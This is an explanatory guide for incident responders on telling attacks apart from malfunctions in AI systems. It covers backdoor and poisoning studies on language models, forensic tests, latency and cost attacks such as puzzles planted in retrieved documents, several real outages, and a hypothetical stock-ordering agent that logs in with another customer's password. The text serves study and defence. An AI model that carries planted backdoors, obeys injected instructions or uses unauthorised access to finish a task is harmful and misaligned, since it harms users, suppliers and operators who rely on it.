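| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoning that lowers accuracy | More errors on many subjects after retraining | Records that arrived in bulk from a few sources |
| Backdoor | Normal results except when the trigger is present | Records that pair the trigger with the odd output |
| Label errors | Confusion between similar classes | One annotator's work, or an ambiguous labelling instruction |
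| Pipeline bug | Errors that follow a rule, such as every label shifted by one row | Code changes just before the team built the dataset |
| Duplicated data | One passage or answer comes up far too often | An import job that ran twice |
| Drift | Gradual decline without any retraining | New products, customers or rules |

Poisoned data and bad data can look the same. A thousand copies of one false review could come from an attacker or from an import job that repeated itself, but a repeated job should leave an extra run in its log. Timing helps distinguish poisoning from drift, because poisoned records can affect a model only through training. If the hash of the weights has not changed since before the errors began, newly poisoned records cannot be the cause. A backdoor from an earlier training run still could be, because it does nothing until someone uses the trigger.

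### How few documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe poisoning by the percentage of training data that an attacker must control, which suggested that large models were fairly safe. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption on language models trained from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered throughout. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

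The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They treated an increase of 50 after the trigger as noticeable damage, and the successful attacks produced increases above 200.

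The backdoored models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. A responder who has only one complaint about gibberish could easily mistake it for a server fault, like the 2025 bug that put Thai words into Claude's English answers. But a server fault garbles answers to unrelated prompts, while this backdoor garbles only answers to prompts that contain the trigger. The responder can collect the garbled conversations, look for a string they share, and run 20 harmless prompts with and without it. If nearly all the prompts with the string produce gibberish and none of the others do, the string sets off the fault. That alone doesn't prove an attack, because a string that is rare in training text can make a model malfunction by accident. Training documents in which the same string precedes random text would be much better evidence of an attack.

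Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. They did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

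*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports the general worry but not 250 documents as a universal threshold. The researchers planted a rule that made an agent download and run an attacker's script, and the backdoor survived later training on clean data. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, their 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough to make models produce gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

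The target behaviour affects how often attacks succeed in fine-tuning too. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested twelve models and found that attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time with a 100-word target text and 11.4% of the time with a 1,000-word one.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) challenge the 2025 result more directly in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a language model to love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, and had it give short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject, but other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still began to name it as their favourite. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This differs from the 2025 result possibly because this version of the attack had no trigger. Without a trigger, clean examples directly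 counteract the behaviour taught by the poisoned ones. When an attack does use a trigger, clean text that never contains it gives the model little reason to forget the response to it.

General damage also depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured how much worse language models predict clean text after training on randomly corrupted data (*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, 2026). The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a vary with model size and training length. If a were 1, for example, adding clean text until there was ten times as much around the same poison would cut the damage to about a tenth. An attacker who wants to make a large model generally worse therefore needs far more material than one who wants a simple backdoor.

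Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used simulated comments to estimate how often comments posted on public web pages would get in. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. The combined rate is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to target nearly 200,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do that. When they had the text rewritten synthetically, as some developers do, the gibberish poison disappeared but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. A planted falsehood may therefore be a more realistic threat than the gibberish in the 2025 experiment,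 and it is easier to mistake for an honest error.

### Comparing inputs and outputs with the baseline

The cheapest test needs only logs. Suppose the shop also has a small model that sorts return requests into ten categories by reason, and customers pay the postage unless the goods are faulty. The responder compares this week's outputs with the baseline, using a drift statistic called the *population stability index* (PSI):

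PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

| Reason given by the model | Baseline | This week | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Changed mind | 40% | 50% | 0.022 |
| Eight other reasons, combined | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. By that rule nothing has happened here, although the "faulty" category has shrunk by a third. The rule can also raise false alarms. If nothing has changed, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about

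(number of categories − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the numbers of requests in the two periods. With ten categories and 100 requests in each period, that is 0.18, well above the supposed limit for stability. The table groups the shop's categories into three, and with 5,000 requests in each period that gives 0.0008, so 0.063 is a real change. It is safer to compare the result with this chance level than with the rule of thumb.

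The responder then does the same for the inputs, such as the product types and the lengths of the messages. If the inputs have changed too, the shop may have sold fewer defective jackets, and the model may be right. If the inputs match the baseline, the model or the software around it has probably changed. The responder can't tell from either result whether records were poisoned or carelessly prepared.

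This test also can't detect some faults. If the returns policy changes but customers keep writing the same messages, the model's inputs and outputs stay the same while more of its answers are wrong. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one of every 10,000 requests would change the PSI by less than a millionth.

### Hashes and the origin of records

Hashes are particularly useful for datasets that are only lists of web addresses, because an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new content at an address already on the list. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that someone could poison 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M (some 40,000 images) this way for about $60. Comparing each download with a hash recorded when the list was made would catch the substitution, but it would also flag every image that a website had resized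 for ordinary reasons.

If records were already bad when the team approved them, the responder needs provenance data showing who supplied each record and when, who labelled it, and which training runs used it. Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends a machine-readable inventory of an AI system's models, datasets and other components, protected by hashes and digital signatures. The institute acknowledges that such an inventory doesn't include analysis of how the system behaves.

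Reading the training records can't replace knowing where they came from. One of the poisoned examples that Draganov and colleagues used to make models favour the United Kingdom is a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the correct answer, "59°". They tried eleven defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and had it remove suspicious examples. In another, a language model rewrote every answer. An attack this subtle is a poor explanation for most wrong answers, so a responder should look for crude errors in the records first.

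### Retraining without the suspect records

If removing some records and retraining makes the fault disappear, those records probably contributed to it. Nelson and colleagues turned this idea into a defence called *reject on negative impact* (RONI), which measures how each email affects a spam filter's training and leaves out the emails that do substantial harm.

RONI is weak against targeted attacks because, as *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) explains, a single poisoned record may barely affect overall accuracy. A variant measures only the effect on the attacker's target, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) objects that the defender would have to know the target. That is a serious problem when screening data before training, but less so for a responder, who already has the wrong output and can measure whether removing records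 changes it. Records that do harm only in combination can evade both versions, so the responder should remove suspect records in groups.

A good result from a model trained only on the suspect records also does not prove that they are harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when a patch was added to them. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%.

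The likely reason is that the first dataset never showed the digits 0 to 4 without a patch, so the classifier could learn to predict the label 7 from the digits alone. With clean pictures included, it had to rely on the patch. In another experiment with a fixed 30,000 examples, a hidden tendency to answer in German was strongest when 30% of the data was poisoned and absent when all of it was. Deleting only some of the poisoned examples could therefore make a backdoor stronger.

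A fair test compares a model trained on the full dataset with one trained without the suspect records. Because training is partly random, the responder should repeat both runs and also try removing the same number of records at random. Suppose the model sorts 12% of faulty goods under "changed mind", and this falls to 3% without 60 suspect records but stays between 11% and 13% without 60 random ones. The suspect records are then almost certainly part of the cause, but the result would be the same whether an attacker planted them or an employee mislabelled them by mistake.

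### From a bad output back to the records

When investigators have no list of suspect records, they can use Poison Forensics, a tool that Shan and colleagues published in 2022. It starts from a single misclassified input, groups the training records by their effect on the model's weights, and makes the model unlearn one group at a time. If the mistake remains, the tool rules that group out, and it repeats the process until only the responsible records are left. In tests on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found about 97% of the poisoned records.

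Those tests began with a known attack, but the tool could trace a batch of accidental labelling errors just as well, because they also change the weights and cause a particular mistake. A responder also shouldn't expect such accuracy with language models. When Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled samples of their own poisoned data, it identified the right source among five about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

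### Looking for a trigger

Blindly searching a model for a trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 million billion three-token strings. A responder with a faulty conversation has far less to search, because the trigger, if there is one, is probably in it. They can delete half the prompt, see whether the fault remains, and continue with the half that still causes it. A 200-word prompt takes about eight rounds if the trigger is a single phrase and no cut splits it. If the fault is intermittent, each round needs many replays.

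If the trigger is ordinary text, finding it may not do much to show whether the behaviour is an attack or a malfunction. An agent that misbehaves only in folders with a certain company's name could have the kind of backdoor that Hu and colleagues built, but bugs that affect only one folder are more common. The agent's output is more informative, because a command that downloads and runs a script from an unknown address is hard to explain as a bug.

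Capability tests would not have revealed the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. Draganov and colleagues audited the finished model by asking it about its favourite things or having it complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes revealed an attack, but less often when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

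| Test | Who can run it | Measured performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing distributions | Anyone with logs and a baseline | Depends on sample size; very likely to miss a rare trigger |
| Comparing hashes | Whoever has the file and a trusted earlier hash | Catches practically any change, including harmless ones |
| Retraining without suspects | Whoever holds the training data and can afford the runs | No general error rate; the responder has to measure random variation |
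| Poison Forensics | Whoever holds both the data and the weights | Over 98% of blamed records were poisoned; found about 97% of the poison |
| Filtering out suspicious records | Whoever holds the training data | None of eleven defences reliably stopped Phantom Transfer |
| Questioning the model | Anyone with access; sentence completion needs open weights | Sometimes detects an attack, less often with a trigger |

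A shop that rents its model can compare distributions, split up a faulty prompt, query the model and try an earlier version. For everything else, it depends on the provider. It helps to ask specific questions, such as whether the provider retrained the model between two dates and which new data sources it used, because the shop can't check a general assurance that the model is normal.

### Sixty wrong labels in one pair

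The shop trained its sorting model on 10,000 return requests in ten categories, about 1,000 in each. Suppose a second person checks all the labels and finds 200 wrong ones. Each error pairs a true category with a false one, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs. If the errors were random, each pair would contain about 2.2 errors on average, and the chance that at least one pair contained nine or more would be less than one in twenty.

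The checker finds 60 faulty items labelled "changed mind". Random slips can't plausibly explain that many, so the errors have a systematic cause. That cause may not be an attacker, because people also make systematic errors when they confuse similar categories or misread instructions.

The labelling records come next. Suppose one annotator, who labelled a tenth of the data, made 54 of the 60 errors. If errors were spread evenly across the data, she would have made about six. She had about 100 faulty items to label, so she got roughly half of them wrong. If the errors involve many kinds of goods and stop on the day her manager clarified the instructions, she was probably confused. If all 54 involve one brand of kettle and she labelled every other faulty item correctly, somebody may have caused the errors deliberately so that customers would pay the postage on broken kettles.

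She could still have an innocent reason. The kettle's manufacturer may handle faults itself, and a supervisor may have told her to put those requests elsewhere. The responder should ask her, look for any such instruction, and check whether the logins to her account came from her usual computer. A software bug would probably leave a different pattern. If an update had swapped two category codes, nearly every record in the affected batch would be wrong, with errors in both directions.

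The kettle errors would barely affect the model's overall accuracy, because 54 records are only about 5% of the faulty items, but they could be most of what the model learned about that kettle. If the shop didn't record who applied each label, the responder can correct the data and retrain, but the verdict should remain undetermined.

### Company F and the missing training logs

The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case with an innocent cause. Company E fine-tuned Company D's model for Company F, using data from several sources. Some of the data was wrongly labelled, and nobody could tell at which stage the errors had been introduced. Company F's assistant made bad business decisions and passed incorrect instructions to a trading partner. Company D said its original model was fine, Company E had no logs of the fine-tuning, and the cause remained undetermined.

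The institute mentions no attacker in this scenario, but Company F would not have known whether there was one. It could have begun by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, as in the call-centre case. If only the fine-tuned model went wrong and Company E still had the data files, Company E could have retrained the model several times, leaving out a different source each time. That might have identified the source of the bad labels, but it would not have shown whether the supplier had made a mistake or planted them.

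In the institute's more optimistic version, Company E keeps full training histories, and an AI tool finds the mislabelled data, isolates it and restores the model before any person gets involved. This would limit the damage, but the tool would have shown only that the labels were wrong. If someone at the supplier had falsified them, Company E might buy from the same supplier again. A person should therefore keep a copy of the original records and ask the supplier how the data came to be mislabelled.

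### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users organised to send it racist and abusive messages, and Tay began to post similar material. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. The incident is ATLAS case study AML.CS0009, whose steps include Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) and Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031).

Some of Tay's offensive posts were not the result of poisoning. Users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me", which a program can do without learning anything. The evidence relevant to the poisoning hypothesis is that, according to the case study, Tay also sent abusive replies to users who had written something harmless.

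Microsoft designed Tay to learn from strangers, so users could corrupt its replies without breaking in. This was arguably a design failure, and Microsoft should have expected abuse. The incident was still an attack, because the users acted on purpose and permission to talk to a chatbot doesn't include permission to corrupt its replies to everyone else. The best evidence of their intent is their coordination, which an investigator could look for in public posts. If many rude people had talked to Tay without such a plan, it might have learned much the same language, but the incident should then have been classified as a malfunction.

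## Denial of AI service or ordinary overload

A chatbot that gives correct answers can still fail its users by responding too late or not at all. It can also cost its owner more to run than it brings in. Prompt injection and poisoned data usually leave evidence in the model's answers, but a team that checks only the quality of those answers may miss an overload, which shows in response times, error counts and the bill.

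Suppose the shop's chatbot normally replies in two seconds, but customers on the first day of the winter sale wait forty. An adversary may be flooding the chatbot with requests, or the sale may just be popular. An overload caused by ordinary customers counts as a malfunction even if every component worked as designed.

### Three ways to exhaust a service

| What the adversary does | ATLAS entry | Innocent rivals |
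| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends a great many requests | Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) | A surge of real users; a program that keeps resending failed requests |
| Sends a few requests that each need a lot of computing | Also AML.T0029; Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) | Customers with long documents or hard questions; an update that lengthens prompts or answers |
| Uses either method, or plants text that gives an agent needless work, to run up the bill | Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), including Excessive Queries (.000) and Agentic Resource Consumption (.002) | An agent caught in a loop; any of the causes above |

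A faulty deployment can look like any of the three. A new version may send each question to the model twice, or leave half the servers unused.

Denial of service and cost harvesting differ mainly in intent. MITRE defines cost harvesting as an attack meant to raise the victim's costs, but says it can also cause delays or make the service completely unavailable. The same flood of requests produces a large bill and few complaints if the shop's cloud service adds servers automatically, but an outage if capacity is fixed. A responder who doesn't know the motive should record both identifiers.

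Requests in a denial-of-service attack may look normal. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that one ordinary-sized input can cause a disproportionate amount of work, so it passes filters that count requests or measure their size. They separate what makes a computation demanding from how the attacker triggers it, which may be through a prompt, a retrieved document, poisoned training data or altered weights.

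### Why a small change can cause a long delay

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a request's arrival to its answer is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

which gives 1/(100 − 80), or 50 milliseconds. An update then makes every answer 20% longer. Capacity falls to 100/1.2, about 83 requests a second, and the average time rises to 1/(83.3 − 80), or 300 milliseconds. Customers wait six times as long, although the number of requests hasn't moved.

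| Situation | Requests per second | Capacity | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 80 | 100 | 50 ms |
| 10% more requests | 88 | 100 | 83 ms |
| 21% more requests | 96.7 | 100 | 300 ms |
| Answers 20% longer | 80 | 83.3 | 300 ms |
| Answers 25% longer | 80 | 80 | Keeps growing |

A fifth more customers, or slightly longer answers from the model, would be enough to cause a sixfold delay. The delay is therefore not evidence of a sixfold increase in requests.

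The effect depends on spare capacity. At 40 requests a second, the same 20% increase in length would raise the average time only from 17 to 23 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues point out that, for attacks in general, the same increase in a model's work can be harmless in one system and disastrous in another, depending on spare capacity, existing limits, queues and what the system does when an answer is late.

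The formula assumes one server that takes one request at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and processing times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. The queue has no maximum length, and nobody gives up or tries again. Real services violate most of these assumptions. For example, customers arrive in bunches when a sale opens, which makes delays longer than the formula predicts.

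Retries are a particular problem because they turn delays into more traffic. Suppose a fifth of all attempts time out and the shop's app resends each one until it gets an answer. The 80 original requests a second then become 80/(1 − 0.2) = 100 attempts a second, which is the server's entire capacity. If the server also keeps working on requests the app has abandoned, the overload can outlast its original cause, and a responder who looks only at current activity may find no cause except the traffic.

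### Servers that handle many requests at once

The assumption that a server handles one request at a time is the least realistic one for language models. Modern servers use *continuous batching*, which means they generate the next token for many requests together and admit a new request as soon as one finishes. A very long answer takes up one place in the batch while shorter requests start and finish in the others.

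Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, tested how well this protects other users. Their server ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with a batch of 16. When half to three-quarters of requests came from an attack designed to produce endless answers, other users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for the first token, and later tokens came about 7% more slowly. These delays were far smaller than the single-queue formula would have predicted.

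The protection failed once the server ran out of memory. A server stores intermediate results for every token in every active conversation in its *key-value cache*. When the cache is full, new requests wait, and the server may interrupt running ones and redo part of their work later. Wang and colleagues designed an attack to keep the cache full. On Qwen3-8B, 180 hostile requests raised the average wait for the first token from 0.15 to 11 seconds. On another model, the wait rose from 0.13 to 98 seconds.

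An older attack sent 4,613 requests to the same Qwen3-8B server without lengthening the wait for the first token. A responder who ranked the two attacks by request count would rank the less disruptive one higher. Cache use and the number of interrupted requests are better measures of the strain, but they don't show who caused it, because customers who all paste long order histories into the chat can also fill a cache.

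Busy periods also help the attacker. When the researchers replayed realistic traffic, the attack cost up to 40% less at busy times, because ordinary users had already filled part of the cache. Evidence of a real surge, such as one caused by a popular sale, therefore doesn't rule out an attack. The researchers tested one open-source serving program on its default settings, with no memory quota for each customer. Wang and colleagues say that strict quotas, limits on answer length and fairer queueing would each weaken the attack, so large commercial services may be less exposed.

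### Making a reasoning model think longer

Reasoning models work through a problem in text, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (*OverThink*, 2025) exploited this by planting puzzles in web pages and files that a model consults while answering someone else's question. The planted text gives the model a plausible reason to solve the puzzle without mentioning it in the reply. One puzzle they favoured was a *Markov decision process*, in which the solver calculates the value of a series of choices. It worked well because it has many small steps that the model can check and redo.

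| System and task | Reasoning tokens without the puzzle | With the puzzle | Quality of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's o1, questions about short passages | 160 | 7,440 (46 times) | 100% correct both times |
| o1, questions about facts that may change | 570 | 7,150 (13 times) | 91% correct before, 95% after |
| Codex, poisoned skill file | 186 | 795 (4.3 times) | Passed all tests |
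| Claude Code, poisoned skill file | 225 | 622 (2.8 times) | Passed all tests |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6, poisoned skill file | 722 | 9,175 (12.7 times) | Passed all tests |

The multiple of 46 is large mainly because the normal answer needed so little reasoning. The puzzle added roughly 7,000 tokens in both o1 tests, a figure more useful to a responder than the multiple. Kumar and colleagues counted tokens rather than seconds, but at 100 tokens a second, the extra tokens would keep a customer waiting about another 70 seconds.

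Counting only reasoning tokens can also understate the extra work. In the skill-file test, Claude Code's reasoning tokens rose 2.8-fold, but its total output rose 4.2-fold. Coding agents sometimes wrote extra files to solve the puzzle.

Newer models were no more resistant. Claude 3.7 used 1,710 reasoning tokens under attack, while Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900. The difference may partly reflect newer models reasoning longer about everything.

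*ReasoningBomb* (2026), a later study of other inputs, reports prompts that produced an average of up to 19,263 reasoning tokens across the models tested. Simple factual questions took 1,222 tokens, a set of trickier questions took 4,276, and problems from a 2024 mathematics competition took 12,338. A student who pastes homework into the shop's chatbot could therefore look much like an attacker if the responder checks only the token count. Results also vary a lot between set-ups. When Kumar and colleagues tried the ReasoningBomb method on o1, reasoning rose by 20% at most.

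*CODE* (2026) describes an attack that plants contradictory material in the documents a model retrieves, to make the model deliberate for longer. The shop could cause the same delay by accident if it leaves last year's returns policy beside the current one, because a reasoning model may spend a long time trying to reconcile them.

Kumar and colleagues tested several defences. Three detectors, Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, flagged none of the attacks. The researchers also had another model filter irrelevant material out of the documents. This stopped the extra reasoning when the puzzle was tied to the subject of the text, but it also removed useful information, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). With a general-purpose puzzle, reasoning stayed at about six times the normal amount and accuracy fell to zero, presumably because the filter kept the puzzle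 and removed the facts. Paraphrasing the documents reduced reasoning to between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal amount, with accuracy of 40% to 50%.

Limiting the model's work looks more practical. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a compute-heavy stage from limits on the results that leave it. For the shop, a 200-word limit on replies wouldn't restrict hidden reasoning, but a cap on total tokens would. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, because an attacker can't alter the question by changing a web page, but they didn't test the idea. A budget also contains accidental loops, so staff can apply one before they know the cause. Customers with hard questions will get worse answers while the budget is in place.

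### Tests that separate an attack from an overload

The total load is the number of requests multiplied by the average work per request, so the responder should find out which of the two has changed. Suppose the chatbot normally handles 2,000 requests a day at an average of 1,500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in total, but yesterday it handled 2,100 requests and used 8 million tokens. Requests rose by only 5%, so most of the increase came from more tokens per request. If the median request still used about 1,500 tokens, most customers had normal conversations and a small number of requests used the extra tokens.

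One agent in a loop could account for all of it. An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, 100 steps use

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens

which matches both the 100 extra requests and the 5 million extra tokens. The responder then has to find out what started the loop. A failed tool that the agent keeps calling suggests a malfunction, and text from an outsider telling the agent to repeat the task suggests an attack. Some instructions are ambiguous. One of MITRE's examples of a hostile instruction tells the agent to look up the latest information online instead of using local data, and a conscientious employee could easily write the same thing.

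The patterns below are what each cause would usually produce.

| Cause | Tokens per request | Accounts and networks | Prompts | Reaction to a rate limit | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile flood | Often normal | Many, with little other activity | Near-copies or meaningless text | Moves to new accounts or addresses | Any time, including a launch |
| Few expensive requests | High | A few accounts, or many that retrieve one document | Similar tasks, or nothing in common except the document | May continue below the limit | Often a busy period |
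| Surge of real users | Normal | Many, with ordinary browsing and buying | Varied, but often on one subject | Many people leave or return later | Follows a sale, release or news story |
| Faulty deployment | Normal or high | Everyone on the affected servers | Unchanged | Little effect if the load is internal | Follows an entry in the change log |
| Retry loop | Normal | One app or one version of it | Exact copies | Continues or gets worse | Follows an outage or an app update |
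| Agent loop | Rises at each step | One session | Each contains the previous one | Pauses, then resumes | Follows a new task, tool or instruction |

The number of networks that traffic comes from is weak evidence by itself. A botnet, a collection of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely, can send traffic from thousands of homes, and a whole company may reach the shop from one internet address. Investigators can also check what else the accounts do. Real customers in a sale look at products and put things in baskets, so accounts that only send long prompts to the chatbot need an explanation.

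Similar prompts are also ambiguous, because thousands of people may ask the same question on the day a product is recalled. Identical prompts sent at fixed intervals usually come from software, and the app's version number may identify it. Comparing prompts doesn't help with an attack like OverThink, because innocent customers wrote them. The responder should instead compare the retrieved documents, remove any that the slow requests share, and replay those requests on an isolated copy of the system.

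A rate limit is a more informative test because the responder chooses when to apply it. If the shop refuses requests from one suspect account and states how long to wait, well-written software will wait, while badly written software will resend the request immediately. If three new accounts start sending the same prompts within a minute, somebody is trying to get round the limit. They could still be an impatient customer with a large batch of questions, so staff should ask before calling it an attack.

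### Three outages and the evidence for them

Providers' notices differ in how they support their explanations. OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) attributes an outage to hostile traffic, while its *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) attributes another to a deployment. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2025) reported attacks just as its new model was attracting huge attention. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a service with traffic from many machines at once.

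| | OpenAI, 8–9 November 2023 | OpenAI, 11 December 2024 | DeepSeek, 27–28 January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's explanation | Abnormal traffic "reflective of a DDoS attack" | A new monitoring service overloaded the system that manages its servers | "Large-scale malicious attacks" |
| Evidence in the notice | Times of updates | The mechanism, a timeline and planned corrections | Times of updates |
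| What the company only asserted | That the traffic pattern resembled an attack | That there was no security incident | That attacks took place and made limits on registration necessary |
| Main rival explanation | Heavy use of new features | None with comparable support | A surge of new users |

In November 2023, OpenAI announced a fix 38 minutes after its first notice, but the outages continued. It first mentioned a possible attack more than seven hours later. It published no request counts, network data or description of how the traffic changed in response to its countermeasures, so outsiders have only one sentence from OpenAI to judge by. Some of the missing information would have helped an attacker, which is a fair reason to withhold it.

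Ordinary demand was high. The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said use of newly announced features was "far exceeding" expectations and predicted more instability. The Stack reported that a group called Anonymous Sudan had claimed the attack on Telegram. Such claims are weak evidence, because a group can gain publicity by taking credit for an outage it didn't cause. OpenAI's change of explanation is somewhat stronger evidence, because the company could already attribute the outages to the popularity of its products, which was a flattering explanation, and had little need to invent an attacker. An attack seems likely, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the outage it caused.

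The December 2024 post-mortem is much more useful. OpenAI installed software to collect measurements from its *clusters*, groups of servers that work together. Every server then began sending requests to its cluster's management system, and the work needed to handle each request grew with the size of the cluster. The total load grew roughly with the square of the number of servers, so a cluster ten times as large would have about a hundred times the load. A test on a smaller cluster had shown no problem.

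Services also kept temporary copies of each other's network addresses, so they kept working for a while after the management system failed. This hid the damage while the rollout continued. Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16, the same minute customers began to notice. Full recovery took until 7:38 because the overload had locked engineers out of the system they needed to remove the new software. As clusters came back, many services downloaded what they needed at once and overloaded some clusters again. A responder who joined at that point could have mistaken the second overload for an attacker's reaction to the repair.

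Classifying this incident as a malfunction is well supported. OpenAI's account traces it to one change at a known time, and that change explains why the test missed the fault, why customers noticed late and why the repair was slow. However, OpenAI published no raw logs, so readers still have to trust its account.

DeepSeek's case is harder to classify. The company first reported trouble at 9:33 p.m. China time on 27 January, and at 12:19 a.m. it blamed attacks and limited new registrations. Limiting registrations would help against both hostile sign-ups and too many genuine ones, so it isn't evidence for either. Almost 17 hours later DeepSeek wrote that it had identified "the issue", without saying what it was. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reports that the company did not answer questions about the source. Ilia Kolochenko,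 head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media UK that DeepSeek might just have been unable to handle its legitimate users.

Outside observers supplied some of the missing evidence. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* describes attackers who quickly adjusted after DeepSeek moved its service to new internet addresses. Traffic that follows a service to a new address is weak evidence of an attack by itself, because real users' software looks up the new address automatically. A change in the method of attack would be better evidence, but NSFOCUS is a security vendor and has a commercial interest in reporting attacks.

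Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*, a report in Chinese state media, names two botnets for hire, RapperBot and HailBot. It also quotes the view of XLab, a Chinese security laboratory that tracks botnets, that the attackers had bought professional services. Orders to attack a named target are hard to mistake for a surge in customer demand. The newspaper's report appeared in January, but XLab's *Botnets Never Die* puts RapperBot's part in an attack on DeepSeek in February, so the botnets may have joined after the outage of 27 January.

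Somebody therefore very likely attacked DeepSeek around that time, but it is much less certain that the attack caused the first slowdown. DeepSeek could settle the question with figures for how much traffic its network filters rejected that evening and how many requests came from accounts that went on to hold ordinary conversations. If the genuine requests alone exceeded its capacity, the incident should be classified as mixed.

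## When an AI agent itself behaves like an attacker

Sometimes the AI system under investigation appears to be the intruder. Suppose the shop has an agent that orders stock, and a supplier complains that the agent logged in with another customer's password and copied a confidential price list. The supplier's logs record an intrusion from the shop's address, but they can't show whether the shop wanted the list, an outsider had taken control of the agent, or the agent took the list on its own while looking for cheaper kettles.

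### Three explanations for the same act

An outsider may have *hijacked* the agent, typically with an injected instruction. Its *operator*, the person or organisation running it, may have *directed* it to break in. Or the agent may have *exceeded its scope*, using unauthorised means to finish an authorised task. In 2024 the security company Trend Micro similarly divided "rogue AI" into subverted, malicious and accidental types.

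| | Hijacked by an outsider | Directed by its operator | Exceeded its scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text that calls for the act | In an email, web page, document or tool result | In the operator's own prompts | None; the task asks for something else |
| Operator's account and history | Ordinary use until the agent read the outside text | Several accounts, a false identity or a series of similar targets | Ordinary use; similar overreach in other runs |
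| Agent's recorded reasoning | Refers to the planted instruction | Treats the target as part of the job | Treats the act as a way to finish the job, and may note that it isn't allowed |
| Verdict on the agent | Attack | Misuse | Malfunction |

Investigators should start at the agent's first unauthorised step and look for an instruction that prompted it. That step may be much less dramatic than the one that caused the complaint. If the stock agent began looking for passwords just after reading an email that told it to, the email is the first thing to investigate. If its only instruction was to find cheaper kettles, hijacking is unlikely, provided the record of what the agent read is complete.

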